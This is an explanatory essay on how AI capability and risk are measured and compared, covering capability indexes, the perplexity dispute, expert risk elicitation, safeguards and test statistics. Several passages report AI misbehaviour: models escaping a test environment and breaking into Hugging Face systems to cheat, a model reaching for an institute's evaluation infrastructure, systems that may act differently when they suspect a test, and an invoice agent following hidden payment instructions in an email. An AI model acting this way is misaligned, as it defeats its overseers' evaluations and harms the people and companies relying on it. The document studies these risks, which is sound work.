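Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to those notes, it uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of data that Anthropic released in December, gives scores of 179.4 for Fable 5.2, 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 186.3 for an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Anthropic tested its own models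 in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in public ones, so the three-point gap between Fable and Astra may be partly due to differences in elicitation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human time. It records how long tasks take skilled professionals and finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If an agent completes 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of day-long ones, its time horizon is two hours. This figure is easy to picture, but a 50% success rate would be useless for a task like paying suppliers, and the time horizon at a 99% success rate could be far shorter.

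METR's tasks also differ in more than length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* (2025) objects that the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long tasks need specialist knowledge, such as machine learning. A longer horizon may therefore reflect better knowledge as well as better persistence. METR reported in a capability update on November 20, 2026 that progress has also made horizons harder to measure. To measure a horizon of a week, evaluators need tasks that take a professional longer than a week, and somebody has to establish how long those tasks take.

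### Is there one general capability?

An index with one ability score per model assumes that a single number can summarise many skills. There is decent evidence for this. In Ren and colleagues' work on safety benchmarks, one score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. This score is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation between models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested the same type of score as an intermediate step in forecasting how well agents would perform.

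But skills can rise together without a common source. Among children of different ages, vocabulary goes up with shoe size because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models may be better at most things because their developers use more data and better methods and work on many skills at once. The 71% figure comes from a varied group of models, but a company's shortlist might contain four models of similar size from the same year. Differences between those four could easily lie in the other 29%.

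General indexes suit narrow systems even less. The narrow invoice agent handles 60 invoices out of 100 but would score close to zero on a general index. Using such an index as the numerator would therefore penalise specialised designs even when they are good at the job. Designers comparing narrow and general systems need a test of the task itself.

### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring a language model's capability without benchmarks, using only how well it predicts text after pretraining and before any further training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks.

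*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss, or log-perplexity. An evaluator takes text the model has not seen, looks up the probability the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If the probabilities were 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be their average, 0.77. A lower loss is better, and perfect prediction would give zero.

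Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so developers should directly track how well models predict. According to 机器之心's summary, a single measure of prediction covers a broad range of abilities, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can indicate abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also calculate it before reinforcement learning, which may bring risks of its own. Pachocki wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

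OpenAI published loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and published Anthropic's loss figures in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from combining OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reports them:

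| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the same scores for the first four models. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all have losses of about 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

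Over longer periods the two measures move in the same direction, as Astra's row shows, but they have sped up at different times. The pace of OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Loss barely moved in that period. OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but progress on ECI did not speed up to match. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect benchmark results but not pretraining loss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

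In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much models improve when loss stays the same. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov notes that this might still be a worthwhile slowdown, and that the pattern could change if a cap led developers to focus entirely on later training.

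The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so loss per token can rise even if the model is no less capable. Another worry is that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's results were similar on code and web text, which is reassuring but doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI's models.

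A model with a lower prediction loss can still give fewer correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that this can happen when the more accurate model is too confident. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. One is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident, which gives a loss of 0.67. The other is right 70% of the time but always 99% confident, and the heavy penalties for its wrong answers raise its loss to 1.39.

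Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make loss look worse with little downside, for example by changing the last part of pretraining, because customers buy the finished product and never see the pretrained model. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable. By contrast, making a model look worse on a broad index would mean either selling a worse product or lying about it.

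The third is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is less safe. In Anthropic's automated alignment audits, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much stronger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. According to 机器之心, Kaplan treats these results as preliminary, partly because Fable showed the most awareness of being tested. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretrained models carry a risk of their own, because they can do more reasoning where nobody can read it.

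Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside loss, so their positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Both approaches would improve on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, which American state laws use as a threshold. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 operations at which California's and New York's laws apply.

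For choosing between designs, though, Kaplan's argument is stronger. A monolithic research assistant and a pipeline built on the same pretrained model would have the same loss, even if they performed very differently. Their ratios would then have equal numerators, so the design with the lower risk would always score higher.

### Why a ratio needs a true zero

Even a good capability index may be unsuitable for division. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Length is a ratio scale because zero metres means no length, so four metres is twice as long as two metres in any unit.

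ECI is an interval scale. Its formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty, or subtracting 100, would leave all its predictions unchanged. A ratio can change completely. Suppose GPT-4o and o1 carried hypothetical risks of 10 and 12:

| Model | Score | Risk | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting 100 from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
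| GPT-4o | 127 | 10 | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 12 | 11.9 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o has the higher ratio with the published scores, but shifting the scores by more than 49.5 points puts o1 ahead. The shift changes nothing about either model, and no experiment could show which zero point is correct.

Multiplying every score by the same number would not change how the designs rank, since it multiplies every ratio equally. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. On either version of the index, o1 has 15.5 more points and 2 more units of risk, so an incremental ratio, which compares the extra risk with the extra capability, would stay the same.

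An evaluator could try to create a true zero by converting ability into odds of success, but the result then depends on the slope in the formula. With a slope of 0.1, o1's 15.5-point lead multiplies the odds by 4.7, which gives o1 a much higher capability-to-risk ratio than GPT-4o. With a slope of 0.01, the same lead multiplies the odds by only 1.17, less than the 1.2-fold difference in risk, so GPT-4o has the higher ratio. Log-perplexity already has a zero, but it means perfect prediction, so capability would have to be defined as something like 1 divided by loss. Halving the loss would then double the capability score, but only because of the choice of formula.

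### Tasks completed and hours saved

Counts of completed tasks have a true zero, so an agent that handles 90 invoices has handled one and a half times as many as one that handles 60. The count leaves out how difficult or valuable each task was, and it covers only the kinds of task in the test. Combining invoices with other work, such as answering suppliers' emails, in a single total requires a weight for each kind of task.

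The choice of tasks can also change what counts as zero capability. Suppose that both agents handle the same 50 easy invoices, that the company already has a simple script for those, and that all the expected damage comes from the harder ones. The general agent then adds 40 invoices to what the company could already do, for a ratio of 40/600, or 0.067. The narrow agent adds 10, for a ratio of 10/200, or 0.05. The general agent now has the higher ratio, although with all the invoices included it had 0.15 to the narrow agent's 0.30. For the company, zero should mean what it could achieve without buying either agent.

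Hours of work saved include that comparison by definition, and they also reflect what happens when an agent fails. Suppose each invoice takes an employee 10 minutes, the general agent gets its other 10 invoices wrong, and each error takes 20 minutes to find and correct. The general agent saves 900 minutes, but staff spend 200 on its errors, so the net saving is 700. If the narrow agent passes the 40 invoices it can't handle straight to staff, it saves 600. The general agent's advantage in capability falls from 50% to 17%. The company must then leave those 200 minutes out of its damage estimate, or the ratio will count the errors twice.

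Hours saved are a poor measure of quality, and they are hard to define for work that people could not have done, such as proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They can also be negative, if checking an agent's work takes longer than doing the job by hand. The ratio then ranks the riskier of two equally unhelpful agents higher. For example, if two agents each waste 10 hours a month, and their expected damage is $100 and $1,000, their ratios are −0.1 and −0.01 hours per dollar.

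## Estimating risk

Risk is harder to measure than capability. An evaluator can watch an agent process invoices, but can't let criminals use a model to see how much harm they do. A company can estimate the risk of everyday accidents, such as wrong payments, by keeping records. For misuse and rare failures, it has to estimate the components of the risk separately and combine them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating risk that the research organisation SaferAI adapted from industries such as nuclear power. An analyst picks a scenario, breaks it into steps, estimates the damage without AI, works out how AI changes each step, and combines the results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack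 and published the full working for one of them, ransomware against smaller firms.

### Defining the harm

"Cyberattacks" is too vague a harm to estimate, so the ransomware model specifies who attacks whom, and how. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. Their targets are firms with 75 to 250 employees. A group gets in through unpatched internet-facing software, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. The harm is the ransom plus the cost of recovery, added up over a year.

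A definition this narrow makes estimates possible but leaves a lot out. For example, the scenario doesn't count the damage if the same group steals data without encrypting anything. Murray and colleagues accept that estimating the effect on cybercrime as a whole would take many more than nine models.

The AI system can also be the attacker, so a risk estimate that lists only human criminals would count the harm from such attacks as zero. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed that July. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat.

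### Damage without AI

The baseline for the ransomware scenario multiplies four factors.

| Factor | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Product of nine steps, each with its own range |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Ransom $50,000 to $400,000, recovery $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

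The product is about $102 million a year. Varying only the number of groups within its plausible range gives products from about $10 million to $410 million.

The researchers calculate each factor separately. To count the groups, they start with about 700 ransomware affiliates, who rent their software from larger gangs. They estimate that about 200 are groups of the right size, that 40% of those target firms this big, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of what is left get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten. To succeed, a group has to complete nine steps, such as getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and copying the data out (85%). Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, and the researchers multiply the nine probabilities to get the overall success rate.

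The number of attempts per year is less certain. Estimating how much work ten people can do gives 150, working backwards from known successes gives 350, and estimating how often a gang needs to get paid gives 400. The researchers settle on 200. But the figure of 350 assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed. At the model's own success rate of 6.4%, it would be nearly 550, which is above the plausible range.

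### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a system adds to what would have happened without it. The ratio should use this figure, since criminals were extorting small firms long before they had language models. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. Everyone starts with some rungs, such as money, skills or a laboratory, and AI can supply others. A model is most dangerous when the person using it lacks only the resources it provides.

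A result about one step toward harm can be misleading. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than those with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many novices completed the practical work. Someone who based a risk model on the protocol study alone would treat writing instructions as the bottleneck, when the bottleneck may be the lab work.

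Murray and colleagues estimated the damage from ransomware if attackers had unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025. They ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every factor from its range of estimates. The middle 90% of results run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, with a most likely value of about $103 million.

The $1 million difference between the baseline ($102 million) and the AI-assisted estimate ($103 million) does not measure how much AI adds, because the two figures were calculated differently. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the AI-assisted estimate is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Using the baseline's method for the AI-assisted case gives roughly $260 million. Neither method gives an average, which is what an expected loss requires. A sound comparison puts both cases through the same simulation and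 compares the averages.

Murray and colleagues do this for all nine scenarios and find that AI raised the average damage in seven. Average damage fell in espionage by states and in ransomware against large firms, partly because the estimators thought AI tools would sometimes mislead skilled attackers. But the estimators also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers an average even if nothing has become safer.

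The analyst also has to decide what "without the system" means. The SaferAI baseline is a world with practically no useful AI. Someone choosing between two new designs should probably compare each with the tools attackers already have. If a free model already offers the same help, a new one adds almost nothing. This is reasonable for a single decision, but the baseline rises with every release. If eight systems in a row each add only 10% to the damage, the total more than doubles.

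### Asking experts

There is no data on attacks by criminals using a model before it exists, so the figures for AI-assisted attacks come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. Experts typically give a best guess and a range, see each other's reasoning, and then revise their estimates.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a single step, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. The study used five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark that records the fastest human team's time on each task. Those times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a language model that could reliably solve that puzzle but nothing harder. Without AI,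 the chance was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

The range at the top is wide because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining estimates in one group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both in the other were 33%. The first group thought that many gangs have limited skills, so a model this good would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average of the five estimates is 48%, but none of them falls between 33% and 55%.

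Only seven experts finished the workshop, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, so the numbers are weak evidence. The disagreement between the two groups is more informative, because both had the same benchmark results and more such results would not have settled it. A trial comparing attackers with and without the model would have helped more.

For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts each gave around 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, over two rounds. They agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. The process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, prompting them to take on five professional roles, such as malware analyst.

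In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies its factors, which widened the gap, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated ones. The range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion comes from the simulated experts, so the human range probably extends higher.

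### How far apart the estimates are

In the best-known study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events) to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). Taking 100,000 deaths as the minimum, this increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

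Medians don't show how much people disagree. A later survey by the same institute put a nearly identical question to 77 people. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. If two forecasters at those points each worked out a capability-to-risk ratio for the same system, their answers would differ by a factor of 200. A wide spread also makes it easy to choose a design whose risk someone has underestimated.

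Parry and colleagues could test part of these forecasts because respondents also predicted the results of the 153-person laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet and 27% of those who also had language models would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%, and virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small to draw firm conclusions from the difference.

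Experts overestimated how much models would help a novice in the lab, but they underestimated how fast models would improve at the troubleshooting test. Most of the experts in the earlier study thought AI wouldn't match top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. An analyst who corrected only one of these errors could end up further from the truth.

When the forecasters learned the results of the trial, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their opinions moved closer together. They said their median forecast would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that models raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. They thought, then, that a fivefold increase in this capability would roughly double the risk.

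### Subtracting the effect of safeguards

The ransomware model assumes that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of. Murray and colleagues say that an analyst could multiply the estimate by the chance that attackers get around the safeguards, but they leave this out because people still manage to jailbreak leading models (trick them into ignoring their restrictions).

If an analyst does include it, the factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds:

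expected damage = damage without AI + chance of access × damage added by AI

Suppose criminals cause $100 million of damage without AI, access to a model would let them cause another $150 million, and safeguards leave a 20% chance that they get access. Expected damage is $100 million plus 20% of $150 million, or $130 million. Multiplying the full $250 million by 20% would give $50 million, as though the safeguards also prevented 80% of the damage that criminals cause without AI.

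In the biology study, the median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It dropped to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaking and the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk, but a developer controls only the protection against jailbreaking. According to CSIS, an updated US framework for DNA screening was due in August 2025 and remained unfinished a year later. Developers shouldn't subtract the effect of mandatory screening from their risk estimates until it is in place.

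The ransomware model also leaves out how defenders respond. They can use AI too, for example to find and patch the flaws that these groups exploit, so this omission may make the estimate too high.

### What clean tests can show

For some failures, an evaluator can run the system many times and count. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 trials without a single serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

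(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

Many estimates assume failure rates far lower than anyone has tested. In the Delegation Risk Framework's example of a research assistant, the component that deploys code has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of deploying something malicious, which would cost $1 million. Supporting that figure would take the equivalent of 30,000 months of use without a malicious deployment, or 15 million deployments if the assistant deploys code 500 times a month. Gooen adds a verifier that reduces the monthly chance to one in a million,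 and supporting that figure would take three million months without a malicious deployment.

The ratio also misleads when testing finds no failures. If the estimated expected loss is zero, the ratio is infinite, however little the system can do. Suppose one agent has no serious failures in 100 trials and another has one in 10,000. The first ranks higher because its ratio is infinite, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3%, compared with about 0.05% for the second.

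Replacing zero with the upper bound avoids an infinite ratio, but the ratio then depends on the amount of testing. If two otherwise identical agents never fail in testing, the one with ten times as many trials gets ten times the ratio. An upper bound is also not an expected value. A common compromise is to add one failure to the count and two trials to the total, which gives 0.1% for 1,000 trials without a failure. This assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before testing, which is implausible for a rare disaster. For a failure that costs $1 million, the same test results give an expected loss of $0, $1,000 or $3,000, depending on the method.

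The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of ten prompts may be closer to ten trials, for which the upper bound is 26%. It also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built an automated monitor to spot models cheating in its evaluations, and treats the results as a lower bound on cheating because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound after 1,000 trials with no detected failures is about 0.37%.

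### When a system suspects a test

Even millions of trials provide little evidence about situations unlike the ones tested. A random sample of prompts doesn't imitate attackers, who look for the one prompt that works and share it. Evaluators also tend to test for failures they have thought of. In one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but a count of successful and failed hacking tasks would not have included it.

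Another problem is evaluation awareness, a system's ability to recognise that it may be in a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that has this ability and can also deceive could appear harmless in tests but behave differently in use.

Suppose a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure but writes in 960 of them that it may be in a test (the figures are invented). Its clean record may not carry over to situations where it doesn't suspect a test, although the results don't show that suspicion improved its behavior or that it would misbehave without it. Only 40 trials contain no sign of suspicion. Forty clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, compared with 0.3% for the full thousand. The upper limit may be even higher than 7%, because the system could have suspected a test in some of those 40 trials without writing it down.

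More trials of the same kind would not help much. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, which covers a model's internal workings as well as its outputs. They could then look for suspicion that the model doesn't express, or alter its internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

### Numbers or capability thresholds

Because risk estimates are so uncertain, many developers rely instead on capability thresholds, which trigger stronger protections. Evaluators can check whether a model solves a task today without guessing how many criminal groups there are or how much a victim will pay. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

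But setting a capability threshold still involves guesswork, because somebody has to decide which task is dangerous enough, and that depends on a view of how the task leads to harm. A threshold also doesn't show how much the required protections reduce the danger. Capability thresholds and risk estimates can be used together. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a six-parameter model to estimate how much crossing certain capability thresholds would change the risk to society, though how much of that risk is acceptable is a separate decision.

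Explicit numbers are also easier to correct. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong, while a prediction of a tenfold rise will look wrong if losses stay flat. Readers can find the mismatch between success rates of 10% and 6.4% in the ransomware baseline only because the researchers published their arithmetic instead of just rating the risk "moderate".

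The estimates may also be good enough for comparing designs even when the estimated totals are unreliable. Suppose criminals could misuse either of two otherwise identical coding agents. One raises a group's chance of running malicious code from 50% to 60%, and the other raises it from 50% to 55%. The first adds twice as much damage whether there is one criminal group or forty, because the number of groups multiplies both results equally. Ranking by ratio requires only these relative risks. The shared uncertainty doesn't cancel, however, when the designs can cause different kinds of harm, such as helping with ransomware and leaking medical records.

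## Many capabilities and many harms in one number

A capability-to-risk ratio uses a single figure for risk, but AI systems can cause different kinds of harm, such as helping with ransomware or leaking medical records. It also uses a single figure for capability, although a system can be excellent at one kind of work and useless at another. To combine several harms or capabilities into one number, somebody has to decide how much each counts, which is a value judgement even if the result looks technical.

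Here are two invented designs, with capabilities out of 100 and risks in arbitrary units.

| Design | Coding | Biology | Cyber risk | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 1 | 4 |

With equal weights, A has an average capability of 55 and an average risk of 2.5, for a ratio of 22. B averages 65 and 2.5, for a ratio of 26, so B ranks higher. If the evaluator instead counts biological risk three times as heavily as cyber risk, A's average risk becomes (4 + 3 × 1)/4 = 1.75, and B's becomes (1 + 3 × 4)/4 = 3.25. The ratios are then about 31 and 20, so A ranks higher even though neither system has changed.

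The weight doesn't have to be as high as three. If biological risk counts k times as much as cyber risk, the two designs tie when

55 × (1 + k)/(4 + k) = 65 × (1 + k)/(1 + 4k), which gives k ≈ 1.32

Two sensible people could easily disagree by more than that.

Equal weights also involve a judgement, because their effect depends on the units. If the evaluator marked biology out of 10 instead of 100, the designs would score 3 and 7, and A would win 16.6 to 13.4 with the weights still equal. Putting every harm in dollars, as RACAP does, moves the judgement to an earlier step, when someone decides how much an infection or a leaked medical record costs.

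Rankings in published scorecards can reverse in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) grades how well AI companies identify risks, and gives Meta 33% and Anthropic 28%. On known risks, which make up 40% of the grade, Anthropic scores 30% and Meta 13%. Both get zero for their search for unknown risks, which makes up another 20%. Meta's lead must therefore come from the remaining 40%, where the published figures imply scores of about 70% for Meta and 40% for Anthropic. Anthropic would come first if known risks made up slightly more than half of the grade and that last part were reduced to make room.

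A total also hides which companies are stronger in which areas. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' written safety policies, and the highest total is Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of the companies would score 54%, because competitors do better than Anthropic in some areas.

### When the danger lies in a combination

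Some dangers don't show up under any weights because they come from combining permissions. Suppose an invoice agent that reads suppliers' emails but can't make payments causes $50 of expected damage a month, and one that makes payments but takes instructions only from staff causes $100. If one agent has both permissions, a criminal can email it a fake invoice with hidden instructions to pay. Expected damage might then be $600 a month rather than $150, with the extra $450 coming from the combination.

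A weighted average can't represent a harm that requires several capabilities at once. For example, an attack might require both specialist knowledge and the ability to act without help, with a score of at least 50 out of 100 on each. If one system scores 100 and 0, another 0 and 100, and a third 50 and 50, only the third can carry out the attack. But its weighted average is always halfway between those of the other two, so no choice of weights gives it the highest score.

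Multiplying the scores works better here, giving 0, 0 and 2,500. But a system with scores of 100 and 25 would also get 2,500, even though it can't carry out the attack. Using the lower of each system's two scores gets all four systems right. The evaluator still has to know which capabilities are dangerous together before choosing a formula.

Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only two of these might be highly intelligent but narrow, or broad but dependent on human oversight. Aguirre wants developers to build such systems, called Tool AI, and wants strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Averaging scores for the three properties would blur this distinction. A system that scores 90, 90 and 30 has the same average as one that scores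 70 on each, but only the second is high on all three.

Customers can add generality to narrow tools, just as they can add agency to low-agency tools, because several narrow tools connected together may be fairly general. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems and wants those systems to keep human oversight. An evaluator therefore has to score the assembled system as well as its parts. Intelligence itself is "very multi-dimensional", in Aguirre's words, so even three scores leave out a lot.

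Some AI safety researchers extend this idea to a space with one axis for every capability. Some regions of this space contain systems too weak to be worth using, and others contain combinations of capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers hope to build "bounded" AI in the region between, where systems are very useful but lack at least one capability needed to cause a catastrophe. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists a great deal but can't plan, persuade or hack.

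Whether such a region exists probably depends on the field. In medical research, for example, knowledge that helps cure a disease can be hard to separate from knowledge that helps spread one. Ren and colleagues found that one score captures most of the variation between chat models, which is also a bad sign because it suggests that skills tend to rise together unless developers work to keep some low. Designers would also need to know where the dangerous region begins, and the biology forecasts, which differed by a factor of 200, suggest that nobody knows this very precisely.

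A company deciding whether to approve an agent needs something more practical. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which links particular capabilities to specific risks and controls. A capability here is a kind of action an agent can take by itself, such as running code or making payments. For example, an agent that can search the internet may read a malicious website that contains instructions for it. The matching controls include filters that look for such instructions and search services that return structured results instead of raw web pages.

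Khoo and colleagues assess two hypothetical agents. The first, which researches topics and writes reports, has 38 possible risks. Its company grades each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and acts only on those that score at least 3 for impact and at least 4 for likelihood. Ten risks remain, with 17 controls between them. The second agent writes and runs web apps for people who can't program. It starts with 48 risks and ends with 25, partly because its company sets the likelihood threshold at 3. The final counts of 10 and 25 therefore don't show that the second agent is two and a half times as risky.

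Unlike a ratio, the framework shows a designer what to change. A team that removes internet access can see which risks disappear and which controls it no longer needs. But setting separate thresholds for impact and likelihood can exclude serious risks. The first company would ignore a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3, however catastrophic it was. Going through capabilities one at a time is also a poor way to find dangerous combinations. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge this, and list "combinatorial risks" among those that may remain after a company has applied all the controls.

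AI developers' safety policies also set thresholds for specific capabilities, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve policies.

### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, publishes composite scores on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers models from 15 developers and reports a Risk Index in each of four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It also gives models a Capability Score and a Safety Score. The platform tests skills such as exploiting software flaws, so greater capability is bad if safety doesn't improve with it.

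The first results cover the year to the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest Risk Index so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because this is a running maximum, lower scores can't reduce it. The Risk Indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early in the year and then fell in the first three domains, while those of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, but neither change the maximum. The figures describe the riskiest model in each domain, so they are of little use to somebody choosing a different one.

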